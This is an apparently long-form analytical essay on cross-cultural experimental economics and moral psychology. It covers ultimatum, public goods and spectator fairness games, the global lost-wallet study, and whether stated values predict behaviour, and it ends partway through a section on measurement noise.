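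The team's 2010 paper, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, reports mean dictator gifts from 26 to 47 per cent and mean ultimatum offers from 25 to 51 per cent. The researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that came from bought food. They estimated that dictator gifts would be about 23 percentage points higher, and ultimatum offers about 20 points higher, in a community that bought all its food and followed a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, than in one that bought no food and followed a local religion. People in larger communities punished more.

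Henrich and colleagues think that markets and world religions spread the norms of fairness toward strangers that let large societies function. The evidence fits this explanation but can't establish it, because nobody assigned villages to markets or religions at random, and fair-minded people may also find it easier to trade. But the dictator game results do rule out the possibility that people everywhere are equally selfish and make higher offers only where they expect rejections, because gifts differed widely even though recipients couldn't reject them.

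Experiments in industrial countries give a different impression. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the Ultimatum Game. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Rejection rates differed between regions of the world, but offers did not. Jiao and Zhao note that a country's score for individualism, which many psychologists consider the most important difference between cultures, predicted neither offers nor rejections.

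Most of these experiments used university students, who live in market economies and are used to dealing with strangers. The procedures also differed between laboratories, which makes modest cultural differences hard to detect. So the meta-analysis doesn't contradict Henrich's results. It's reasonable to expect similar offers from students in Tokyo and Tel Aviv, but not to assume that everyone else makes them too.

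### Punishing the generous and favouring compatriots

But students don't always behave alike. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had 1,120 participants in 16 cities, mostly students, play the public goods game with 20 tokens in groups of four for ten rounds. In one version, they could only contribute. In the other, they saw each member's contribution after every round and could pay one token to take three from another member.

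Economists had expected punishment to make people cooperate, because players in earlier experiments mostly used it against free riders, who live off others' contributions. Players in all 16 cities punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished high contributors as heavily as low ones.

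This affected how much everyone earned. When players could punish each other, Bostonians contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens and Athenians fewer than 6. Without punishment, the cities' contributions were closer together. Most of the measured difference between Boston and Athens therefore appeared only when the rules allowed punishment.

It's less clear that the players disagreed about morality. Someone who has lost tokens to punishment may suspect the most generous member of the group, who is often the punisher, and take revenge. If so, Athenians and Bostonians might agree that everyone should contribute but disagree about whether a fellow player has the right to enforce it. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences. That fits with players seeing punishment as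 a stranger's interference rather than a legitimate sanction, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) found much less variation in how people treat foreigners. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* describes an experiment in which 18,411 people played a two-person version of the cooperation problem. Each player had some money and could send any part of it to a partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner, or someone whose nationality the player didn't know. People cooperated more with compatriots, and this preference was similarly strong across the 42 nations. Whether people decided in private or in public made little difference.

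People who agree on a rule of favoring compatriots can still want opposite outcomes. If Leila and Piet each send more money to people from their own country, they are following the same rule but favoring different people.

Similar favouritism in this game doesn't mean that cultures agree about partiality in general. Cappelen, Enke and Bertil Tungodden studied moral universalism, meaning how far people treat strangers as they treat those close to them. They found large variation both within and across countries, and attributed nearly all of it to differing moral views about how to treat different types of relationships. Their study used hypothetical choices and included closer ties such as family, so the two results can both be right. People in different countries may similarly favour compatriots over foreigners but disagree about how much they owe a cousin.

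An apparent preference for one's own group can also come from a wish to help people in need. Pisor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tsimane players saw photographs of strangers from their own and other ethnic groups and decided who should get some coins. They were 60 per cent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets. In interviews afterwards, many said they wanted to help people in greater need, and the Tsimane generally think they have less than their neighbours. The coins went mostly to other Tsimane, but the players may have been following an impartial principle.

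### Dividing other people's money

In most economic games, players' decisions affect their own earnings, so it is hard to separate what they think is fair from what they want for themselves. Spectator experiments avoid this by asking uninvolved people to divide money between two others. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest one so far, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries.

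The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators in 2018, aiming for representative samples. The 60 countries contain about 80 per cent of the world's population, according to an early presentation of *Fairness Across the World* by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020). Each spectator made one decision about two workers from an online labour market who had done the same job. One had provisionally earned $6 and the other nothing, with the sums adjusted to local prices. The spectator could leave the earnings unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give both workers $3. According to the study's plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Fairness Across the World* (2019), the researchers told spectators that their choice would have real consequences, whereas most surveys ask hypothetical questions.

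The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three conditions. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the merit condition, the more productive worker got it. The third condition also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost, so giving both workers the same amount left them with $2 each.

The researchers measured how much inequality a spectator accepted by dividing the difference between the two workers' earnings by their sum. This gives 1 if one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar 2026) reports averages of 0.366 for luck and 0.678 for merit from the published version of the study, so people accepted 85 per cent more inequality when it came from performance. When half the transferred money was lost, they accepted only 14 per cent more than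 in the luck condition, according to *Merit or luck?* (Mercer 2026). That's rather surprising for economists, who have often assumed that people tolerate inequality mainly because reducing it is wasteful.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of fairness. Suppose worker A makes 20 objects and worker B makes 10, but by luck A's sell for $1 each and B's for $4, so they earn $60 in total. An egalitarian thinks inequality is unfair whatever its source, and gives each worker $30. A meritocrat accepts inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. A made two thirds of the objects, so a meritocrat gives A $40 and B $20. A libertarian, in the researchers' sense, accepts both kinds of inequality as long as nobody broke the rules, and leaves A with $20 and B with $40.

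Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers can't tell which view any one of them holds. Instead, they estimate each view's share of a country's population by comparing the luck and merit groups. Suppose 30 per cent of the luck group and 80 per cent of the merit group leave one worker with more. The 30 per cent who accept inequality even from luck are libertarians, and the 20 per cent who insist on equality even for unequal work are egalitarians. The remaining 50 per cent are meritocrats, who would accept inequality from merit but not from luck. This method assumes that hardly anyone would accept inequality from luck but reject it from merit, which seems safe.

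Worldwide, about 37 per cent of people were meritocrats, 37 per cent were libertarians and 27 per cent were egalitarians (the figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding). The countries were very different:

- Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70 per cent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65.
- China had the largest share of libertarians, at 71 per cent, followed by Vietnam at 64 and Uganda at 63.
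- The share of egalitarians varied considerably less between countries, although egalitarians were somewhat more common in poorer and less individualistic ones.

The countries differ in which choice most people make, as well as in how strongly they lean. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from luck, and a large majority of them split the money equally. In China, a large majority left the lucky worker with more. Seventy per cent of Canadians are meritocrats, so at most 30 per cent can be libertarians, and the libertarian share is at least 41 percentage points higher in China than in Canada.

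Countries were much closer in the merit condition. Almås and colleagues conclude that the variation in fairness views largely reflects disagreement over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. People outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck than people inside it, but less inequality from merit. Averaging the two conditions would therefore understate how differently the two groups think.

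Comparing only two countries can also mislead. Almås and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every condition. The United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians, but the two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, so the gap is not evidence that Americans care more about merit.

### Does leaving the money alone mean approving of luck?

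In a spectator experiment, researchers infer a principle from an act, and here the act may be doing nothing. A Chinese spectator who leaves one worker with $6 may think the lottery was a fair way to decide, or that it isn't his place to take money from a stranger.

Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) tested this with students at elite universities in China and France, who decided whether to redistribute real money between two workers. Chinese students were more likely than French students to leave the starting split alone, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. Someone who simply likes inequality should have wanted to change the fairly equal split. Among the students who did change the split, the Chinese students treated merit and luck differently. That comparison is a little biased against the libertarian explanation, because it excludes exactly the people who would be libertarians, but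 it still suggests that part of the 71 per cent reflects reluctance to interfere.

*Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a large survey in which people in China rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck, as Americans do. But China looks very unlike the West when spectators have to divide money, so on this subject, moving from stated principle to behaviour seems to make the difference larger. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different samples and questions, and a person can think luck is a less fair source of inequality than talent without thinking that anyone should correct the inequality it causes.

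People in different cultures may also understand "luck" differently. Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures don't recognise luck at all and see a meaning behind every event. A spectator who believes that God or fate chose the winner is judging a different situation from a Norwegian who thinks the choice was random. Their disagreement might then resemble the one between Asch's son and his visitor, who differed about the next world rather than about what children owe their parents.

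The difference between China and Norway persists in other settings. In a later experiment, more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute a reward between two children who had completed the same task. Norwegians were far more likely to give the children equal shares. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) attributes part of the gap to the belief that children should learn that life is unfair. That belief is partly moral and partly a prediction about what will help a child later, so even here it's hard to say how much of the disagreement is fundamental.

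Beliefs about facts matter even more when people judge a whole country rather than two workers. Spectators knew exactly why one worker had more, but nobody knows this about a real economy. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) explains that two people who both think income should follow effort can disagree about how much inequality to accept. If one thinks the rich mostly worked for their money and the other thinks they mostly inherited it, they will vote differently on a tax. The experiment removes this kind of disagreement by design, yet countries still differed greatly over inequality due to luck.

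### What the games measure

Players often have to work out what an unfamiliar game is about. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger brought a public goods game to the Orma, herders in Kenya, they called it the *harambee* game, after the Kenyan custom of raising money for projects such as schools. They then contributed generously. The Au and Gnau may have rejected large offers because, in their societies, accepting a gift creates a debt and puts the receiver in a weaker position.

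This objection is serious if researchers want to compare how people in different cultures respond to the same act. A large offer in Papua New Guinea may be a claim on someone's future help, whereas in Zurich it carries no such obligation. Henrich and colleagues reply that people's interpretations are part of what the games measure, since a player who applies a local rule to a new situation shows which rule comes naturally. That is a good reason to study how people play, but a weaker reason to treat a 20-point difference in offers as a 20-point difference in fairness.

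Anonymity causes a related problem. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, a researcher on Pisor's team showed players photographs of the villagers who might gain or lose. Players said they wanted to help the "weak" and punish "moneyheads", and they were more generous and more punitive than people in anonymous games. They were also two to three times as likely as players of anonymous games in neighbouring communities to connect the game with their daily lives. A village that seems stingy towards strangers may therefore be generous towards a neighbour in need. One reply is that anonymous games are still useful for studying how people treat strangers, which is the relevant question in a large society. But that would make Henrich's average offers weak evidence of how kind the Machiguenga are to each other.

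Most experiments don't support critics' suspicion that people are generous only because the sums are small. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies with much higher stakes. In one Ultimatum Game in Indonesia, offers hardly changed when the sum rose to three months' income, although responders rejected fewer of them. Exceptions include an Indian study in which offers fell steadily as the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees.

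Yamagishi and colleagues instead gave each player several stakes in turn. In their first experiment, residents of suburban Tokyo decided whether to give 300, 800 or 1,500 yen to a partner, who would receive double. Among people who had given nothing in a separate game with a single stake of 1,000 yen, 71.5 per cent cooperated at the lowest stake, 49 per cent at the middle one and 24.5 per cent at the highest. The researchers call them moral bargain hunters, people who give when they can buy a good opinion of themselves cheaply. This makes it hard to infer a fixed level of generosity from a single game. It matters less for comparisons between countries if everyone faces one stake worth about the same in local terms, unless bargain hunting is more common in some countries than in others. The researchers suggest studying whether it is.

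Spectators have the opposite problem, because their generosity costs them nothing. Their choices affect only other people's money, so they are closer to judgments about fairness than a dictator's gift is. The lack of a personal stake doesn't seem to distort the results much. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high stakes did not significantly change measured fairness preferences, and that hypothetical questions about realistic situations were informative too. It also found that most people hold intermediate positions, with fewer being strict egalitarians or strict libertarians, so the three types in the global study probably oversimplify the participants' views.

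Finally, games may measure what people think others expect of them instead of what they value. Someone who contributes to a public good because everyone else does may stop when the others stop. To shift players' outlook towards the individual or the group, Jiao and Zhao had Chinese students circle words such as "I" or "we" in a story and imagine a player or a team about to play a tennis final. Students given the individualistic texts then gave less in the Dictator Game and accepted fewer offers in the Ultimatum Game. If such exercises can change behaviour, a game is a poor guide to lasting values. But the effect on gifts was small, and the analysis treated ten decisions by one student as if they came from ten students, which makes results look more certain than they are.

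Expectations matter in the Ultimatum Game and the public goods game, where a sensible player has to predict what others will do. They matter less in the Dictator Game and least for a spectator, who has no earnings to protect and nobody to fear. Even so, spectators disagreed widely about how to treat luck. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) reports that fairness types from games also correlate with large differences in support for taxes and transfers in the United States and five European countries, so the choices aren't just a response to an odd experiment. Some spectators may have been following a norm against meddling with other people's pay. But whether a stranger should correct someone else's bad luck is also a moral question, and people in Norway and China seem to answer it differently.

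## Do the values people state predict what they do?

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on people who, unlike players in economic games, did not know they were being studied. Thirteen research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets to people such as hotel receptionists in 355 cities across 40 countries. Researchers have since compared the results with surveys from the same countries. This comparison is probably the best test so far of whether what people in a country say about morality predicts what people there do.

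### The wallet experiment

Each assistant took a wallet to the front desk of a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place. The assistant said it had been lying in the street around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving contact details. The wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held cash worth $13.45 at local prices. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

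Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries. On average, employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries, and the increase was about as large in countries with low reporting rates as in those with high ones. This resembles the trolley cases, where countries also ranked the situations in the same order but differed in their overall rates.

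Most people didn't expect more honesty when more money was at stake. Only 29 per cent of 279 leading academic economists predicted that reporting would rise with the sum. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the reporting rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger.

Cohn and colleagues explain this by two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. As evidence of the first, putting a key in the wallet raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points in the same three countries, although a key is useful only to its owner. The second is supported by a survey in which respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Adding a key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

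Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, add that 89 per cent of people surveyed in these three countries called keeping a lost wallet somewhat or very inappropriate. Yet employees there failed to report more than half of the empty wallets. The survey respondents and the employees were different people, however, and failing to write an email isn't quite the same as keeping a wallet. An employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would count as not having reported it. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked for differences in email use, lost-property laws and the risk of getting caught, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the gaps between countries. A local custom of holding lost property at the desk would be harder to rule out.

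### Which survey answers predict the wallets?

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared eight survey measures with the reporting rates. The table shows how many more wallets per hundred employees reported in a country that scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. (If scores follow a bell curve, a country one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about five in six countries.)

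| Measure | What it asks | Extra wallets reported per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a lost item | How likely a stranger would be to return a small lost item | 10.7 |
| Generalized morality | Whether "tolerance and respect for other people" is among the most important qualities for children to learn | 10.2 |
| Generalized trust | Whether most people can be trusted | 9.5 |
| Universal moral values | How much someone values fairness and rights compared with loyalty and authority | 6.8 |
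| Civic cooperation | How justifiable it is to claim benefits wrongly, dodge fares or take bribes | 6.4 |
| Altruism (Global Preference Survey) | Willingness to give to good causes | Close to 0 |
| Positive reciprocity (Global Preference Survey) | Willingness to return favours | Close to 0 |
| Trust (Global Preference Survey) | Whether people have only the best intentions | Close to 0 |

The question about lost items nearly describes the experiment itself, so the researchers used it as a benchmark. Two much broader questions predicted wallet returns nearly as well. *Civic Honesty and Cultures of Trust* (Bjørnskov, 2021) also found that trust and wallet returns were strongly correlated across 38 countries and across 105 European regions.

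But these results are weaker evidence about values than they seem. The questions about trust and lost items measure beliefs about other people, and a dishonest person can correctly believe that most people are honest. Of the three best predictors, only generalized morality is a stated principle, and it concerns tolerance and respect, which have no obvious connection with lost property. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat it as a sign that people extend moral concern beyond their family and social group.

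The civic cooperation questions, which ask people to judge dishonest acts, predicted behaviour less well than the general principle did. Some of that difference may be chance, since there were fewer than 40 countries, and people may also be unwilling to tell an interviewer that they approve of bribes. Still, these results don't suggest that surveys predict behaviour better when they ask about acts instead of principles.

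Even good predictors leave much of the variation between countries unexplained. In the 30 countries where measurement error could be corrected for, the correlation between generalized trust and reporting rates rose from 0.58 to 0.69. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so trust accounts for about a third of the variation in reporting rates before the correction and just under half after it.

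Wallet reporting helps explain some differences in other behaviour that answers to the trust question don't explain. An earlier experiment recorded how often each country's postal service returned wrongly addressed international letters. Trust alone accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in return rates between countries, and adding wallet reporting raised this to 26 per cent.

### Questions chosen by experiment

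The failure of the Global Preference Survey is surprising because its designers worked unusually hard to connect their questions with behaviour. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* describes an initial study in Germany. For each trait, participants answered many differently worded questions and took part in several experiments with real money. The designers kept and weighted the questions according to how well they predicted people's choices in the experiments.

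The final survey has 12 items on patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, and positive and negative reciprocity, which mean returning kindness and retaliating against unfairness. In one item on positive reciprocity, respondents imagine that they are lost and a stranger takes them to their destination. They then choose a thank-you present from six that cost between 5 and 30 euros. Gallup tested the items in 22 countries before interviewing 80,000 people in 76 countries, and adjusted the sums of money to local incomes.

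In almost all the countries surveyed, people who scored higher on the social traits were more likely to report giving money, volunteering or helping strangers. People in countries with higher average scores also reported more donations and volunteering. But the same people supplied both sets of answers, so a wish to appear generous could have produced part of the pattern.

Tannenbaum and colleagues have a good explanation for why the survey question about trust predicts so poorly whether people return lost wallets. The designers chose the question because it predicted who would risk money on a stranger in a game, but a lost wallet tests whether the stranger who finds it deserves to be trusted.

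That doesn't explain the result for altruism, since the experiment with the key suggests that concern for the owner moves people to report a wallet. A more likely problem is that the designers tested their questions on individuals in one country. Within Germany, someone who says she would donate 300 of an unexpected 1,000 euros is probably more generous than someone who says 50. But if people in another country habitually name larger sums to interviewers, the question could rank people correctly within each country and still rank the two countries wrongly, and a test conducted only in Germany wouldn't reveal the error.

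The designers also compared the Global Preference Survey with the World Values Survey. Across 35 countries, the two surveys' measures of altruism had a rank correlation of only 0.20, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. This may be because the World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone who wants to do good for society, whereas the Global Preference Survey asks about giving money away. Whether one country ranks as more altruistic than another can therefore depend on which survey is used.

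Two questions meant to measure trust had a moderate correlation of 0.49 across 60 countries. They aren't interchangeable, though, because only one of them predicts whether people return wallets.

### Do individuals act on their values?

In the wallet studies, the survey respondents and the employees were different people, so the studies don't compare anyone's answers with their own behaviour. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) made this comparison in *Measuring Trust*. They surveyed Harvard undergraduates, 196 of whom played a trust game a few weeks later. In the game, one player can send up to $15 to a partner, the experimenter doubles that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. Sending money shows trust, and returning it shows trustworthiness.

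The students' answers to standard questions about trust didn't reliably predict how much they sent, but did predict how much they gave back, with a correlation of 0.34. Perhaps people judge others by themselves, so trustworthy people assume others are trustworthy. If so, a country where many people say strangers can be trusted may have many trustworthy people, which would explain why this question predicts wallet returns so well.

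Questions about past behaviour, such as how often students lent money or left their door unlocked, predicted the amount sent in the trust game a little better than questions about attitudes did, with a correlation of 0.22. Glaeser and colleagues also asked students how much they would value an envelope containing $10 and addressed to them if an experimenter dropped it in a public place. Students who put a high value on it were presumably counting on strangers to return it. The correlation between this value and the amount they sent was only 0.16, so one measure of a student's trusting behaviour was a poor guide to the other. Two fairly precise questions about trusting strangers predicted both measures, but the broader questions didn't reliably predict either.

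More recent results are similar. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 1,843 Americans and Germans who had described their own habits and then played games. Self-reported helping correlated at 0.27 with giving in the Dictator Game, and self-reported moral courage correlated at 0.24 with sending a message to confront a player who had taken other people's money. Self-reported willingness to punish free riders did not predict punishment in the public goods game.

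A correlation of 0.27 means that the questionnaire and the game share about 7 per cent of their variation. The stakes were low, at no more than $1.25 for all the games together. Only 743 of the players earned money that depended on their choices, and some knew that the other players were fictitious, so some of the recorded choices were closer to hypothetical choices than to real behaviour.

Noise explains part of the weakness. Players often change their choices when they repeat a game. Binder and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.6 between a player's choices six weeks apart, and 0.36 after about four months. A measure that agrees poorly with itself can't agree well with anything else. The usual formula is

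observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly consistent measure. If the game has a reliability of 0.6 and the questionnaire 0.75, the square root is about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.27 would then imply a true one of about 0.4. That's a real connection, but even without any noise, many people who describe themselves as generous would keep the money.

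People's choices in games have some connection with their everyday behaviour. Binder and colleagues cite studies that link these choices to how people monitor and punish others in the field, and to careers in health care and public service. But they consider the games too unreliable for assessing individuals. A game may help to show that nurses are more generous than bankers on average, but it can't reliably predict whether a particular nurse will return a wallet.

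All these participants lived in rich countries. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, studied more than 600 people at eight sites, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu, and townspeople in Siberia. The researchers asked them to name up to five behaviours that make someone good and five that make someone bad, rather than giving them a ready-made list of values.

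Across the sites, people most prominently associated goodness with generosity, helpfulness and honesty, and badness with theft, dishonesty and violence. But on Yasawa the most prominent answer was going to church, and in Mauritius it was speaking politely. Many people left out things they almost certainly disapprove of (only 235 of 650 mentioned theft), so the lists show what came to mind, not everything people believed.

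Participants also played the game with 30 coins and two cups, in which a player can secretly break the rules to favour himself or his own community over someone far away. People who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules. Belief in a god who knows about and punishes wrongdoing was a better predictor. When the researchers asked what the game was about, only 31 people mentioned fairness, honesty or cheating. Some players may have valued honesty without thinking the game had much to do with it.

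Answers to more specific questions may predict behaviour better. Purzycki and colleagues describe an earlier study in nine Tsimane villages in Bolivia, in which players of a Dictator Game said what the morally correct offer would be. Those who named a larger sum generally gave more. The question was about the same act the researchers measured, so one would expect a closer match. But the players answered after making their offers, and some may have been justifying what they had just done.

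*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) compared general and specific values in the Netherlands. How much weight people gave to care and fairness didn't reliably predict whether they volunteered or how many hours they spent looking after others. In a second study, values such as fairness and group loyalty did predict compliance with Covid-19 rules, but including them explained at most 2.7 percentage points more of the variation in compliance than age, sex and education alone.

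A third study looked at how often people ate meat substitutes. General values added only half a percentage point to the explained variation, while values about animal welfare added nearly five more points. Neither did much to predict how often people ate chicken. All this behaviour was self-reported, and it doesn't depend on values alone. Someone with no sick relatives, for example, has less occasion to provide care, however much she believes in it.

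Van den Berg and colleagues think that a general value can fail to affect behaviour at any step between noticing a moral problem and acting on it. The same value can also support opposite acts. One man driving his mother to hospital in an emergency may speed because he cares about her, while another may keep to the limit because he cares about pedestrians. Both could give care the highest score on a questionnaire. People can therefore agree on a principle and act differently, and measuring "care" more accurately would not predict which man will speed.

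### Why countries are easier to predict than people

Averaging is one reason the links are stronger between countries than between individuals. An employee may fail to report a wallet because she had a busy afternoon or mistyped the address, so a single wallet is weak evidence of her honesty. The researchers handed in about 400 wallets in a typical country, and over that many, such accidents largely cancel out. Chance will usually shift a rate based on 400 wallets by no more than about 5 percentage points. Survey averages become more precise in the same way.

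Averaging also removes real differences between compatriots. Suppose that the between-country share is the same for a survey answer and for an act. The correlation among all individuals is then

share × correlation between countries + (1 − share) × correlation among compatriots

If differences between countries account for 10 per cent of the variation in both stated values and behaviour, and the two correlate at 0.6 between countries and 0.1 among compatriots, the correlation across all individuals is 0.06 + 0.09, or 0.15. Researchers will therefore correctly report a strong link when they compare countries and a weak one when they compare individuals.

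Averaging survey answers only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If everyone in a country understates their own generosity because they compare themselves with very generous neighbours, interviewing another thousand people will reproduce the same error. This may be why the Global Preference Survey can predict what individuals do within a country but not in which countries people are more likely to return lost wallets.

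Institutions can also create a correlation between trust and honesty. Suppose the post office in Leila's town requires clerks to record every lost item and contact its owner, while the one in Piet's town has no such rule. Clerks report 90 per cent of lost wallets in Leila's town and 30 per cent in Piet's, so people in Leila's town learn to trust strangers and people in Piet's learn to be careful. Within each town, trusting and distrustful clerks behave alike. A comparison of the two towns would still show that trust goes with honesty, even though the clerks' beliefs about strangers had no effect on whether they returned wallets.

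There is some evidence for this explanation. Cohn and colleagues found more honesty in countries with better education and more inclusive political institutions. *Public-Sector Honesty and Corruption*, which builds on the wallet data, attributes the honesty of public employees to the culture of both the public sector and the wider society. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, answers to the question about tolerance and respect accounted for 59 per cent of the variation between countries in government effectiveness, as rated by the World Bank. The question may predict wallet returns partly because the answers indicate how well a country is governed. The influence could also run the other way, since honest people probably find it easier to build effective public institutions.

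To separate the effect of a person's own values from that of the community's, Purzycki and colleagues tested whether people followed the rules more often where more of their neighbours had listed honesty or dishonesty, after accounting for whether they had listed it themselves. The communities varied. In Lovu, a Fijian community of Indian descent, 40 of the 76 players listed honesty as a mark of a good person, compared with one of 76 in the inland villages on Tanna, in Vanuatu. But with only eight communities to compare, the result was inconclusive.

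## Are the differences smaller in action when both are put on one scale?

A values questionnaire produces ratings and the wallet experiment produced emails, so the two are not directly comparable. The between-country share puts both on one scale, because it runs from 0 to 100 per cent whatever is measured. If moral differences between cultures shrink in action, the share should be lower for verdicts than for stated principles, and lowest for behaviour.

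### Estimating a share for the wallets

Cohn and colleagues reported how often employees in each country contacted a wallet's owner. Their figures and the later analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues are enough for a rough estimate of the share of the variation that lies between countries.

For a yes-or-no act, the total variance among individuals depends only on the proportion p who perform it:

total variance = p × (1 − p)

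The reporting rates of 40 per cent without money and 51 per cent with it have a midpoint of 45.5 per cent, so the total variance is 0.455 × 0.545, or about 0.248. (The exact midpoint hardly matters. At 40 per cent the result would be 0.24, and it can never exceed 0.25.)

Tannenbaum and colleagues say that a difference of 10.65 percentage points equals 0.54 standard deviations of reporting rates across countries. One standard deviation is therefore 10.65 ÷ 0.54, or about 19.7 points (0.197 as a proportion). The variance between countries is the square of this, 0.039, which is about 16 per cent of 0.248.

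That is probably a bit high. National rates ran from 14 to 76 per cent, and 40 countries spaced evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of only 18 points, which gives a share of 13 per cent. The results for trust suggest a lower figure still. Reporting rates rose by 9.5 points for each standard deviation of trust, and their correlation with trust was 0.58. Dividing 9.5 by 0.58 gives a standard deviation of about 16 points and a share of 11 per cent, although the correlation comes from only 30 of the countries. A reasonable estimate is 11 to 16 per cent.

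If two randomly chosen employees from the same country are each handed a wallet, one will report it and the other won't about 42 to 44 per cent of the time. If they come from different countries, the figure is about 50 per cent.

### The shares side by side

The table puts this estimate beside figures for stated principles and verdicts.

| Level | Measure | Between-country share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
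| Stated principle | Moral identity, 67 countries | 12.3% | Elbæk and colleagues |
| Stated principle | Importance of cooperation, 67 countries | 9.6% | Elbæk and colleagues |
| Stated principle | Moral circle, 67 countries | 4.5% | Elbæk and colleagues |
| Stated principle | Openness versus conservation, students in 8 countries | 14–26% | Calculated from Vauclair and colleagues |
| Self-description | Negative reciprocity, 76 countries | 7.0% | *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* |
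| Belief about others | Trust, 76 countries | 8.2% | *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* |
| Self-description and imagined choice | Altruism, 76 countries | 12.3% | *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* |
| Self-description and imagined choice | Positive reciprocity, 76 countries | 12.0% | *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* |
| Imagined choice | Intended giving, 67 countries | 10.7% | Elbæk and colleagues |
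| Verdict | Divorce, abortion and three other acts, students in 8 countries | 26% | Calculated from Vauclair and colleagues |
| Verdict | Questions about sexuality, World Values Survey | 31% | *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* |
| Behaviour | Reporting a lost wallet, 40 countries | 11–16% | Calculated from Cohn and colleagues and Tannenbaum and colleagues |

The estimate for the wallets is about the same as the shares for moral identity and altruism, and higher than those for the moral circle and negative reciprocity, so the differences are not smallest in behaviour. The estimate is lower than the shares for verdicts, but those verdicts are mostly about sex, marriage and death. Attitudes to dishonest acts form a separate group in *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?*, so a fair comparison with the wallets would use verdicts on dishonesty.

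In the three countries where researchers asked about keeping a lost wallet, 89 per cent of people disapproved. If people elsewhere disapprove about as much, then countries differ more in what people do with lost wallets than in what they think is right. But we can't safely assume that the other 37 countries are similar.

Comparing measures from the same people avoids some of these problems. In the 28 countries where Elbæk and colleagues had nationally representative samples, the shares were about 8 per cent for moral identity, 7 for cooperation, 4 for the moral circle and 11 for intended giving. Countries therefore differed most on intended giving, the measure closest to an action.

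The Global Preference Survey has a similar pattern. It measured negative reciprocity and trust only by asking people to describe themselves or state a belief. It measured altruism and positive reciprocity partly by asking people to imagine a specific choice, and both have higher shares. So do the survey's two non-moral traits, patience (13.5 per cent) and risk taking (9.0 per cent), which it also measured partly with imagined choices. Six traits are too few to prove much, and they differ in subject as well as in the kind of question. Still, if concrete questions made countries' answers more alike, one would expect the traits measured partly with imagined choices to have lower shares.

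The survey's country averages often differed clearly despite these small shares. Country accounts for only 12.3 per cent of the variation in altruism, yet 80 per cent of the 2,850 pairs of countries have significantly different averages. With about 1,000 respondents in a typical country, researchers can reliably detect even modest differences.

### How noise lowers the share

One objection is that a single wallet is a much cruder measure than a questionnaire. Random errors add to the variation among individuals but largely cancel out in a country's average, so they lower the share of variation that lies between countries.

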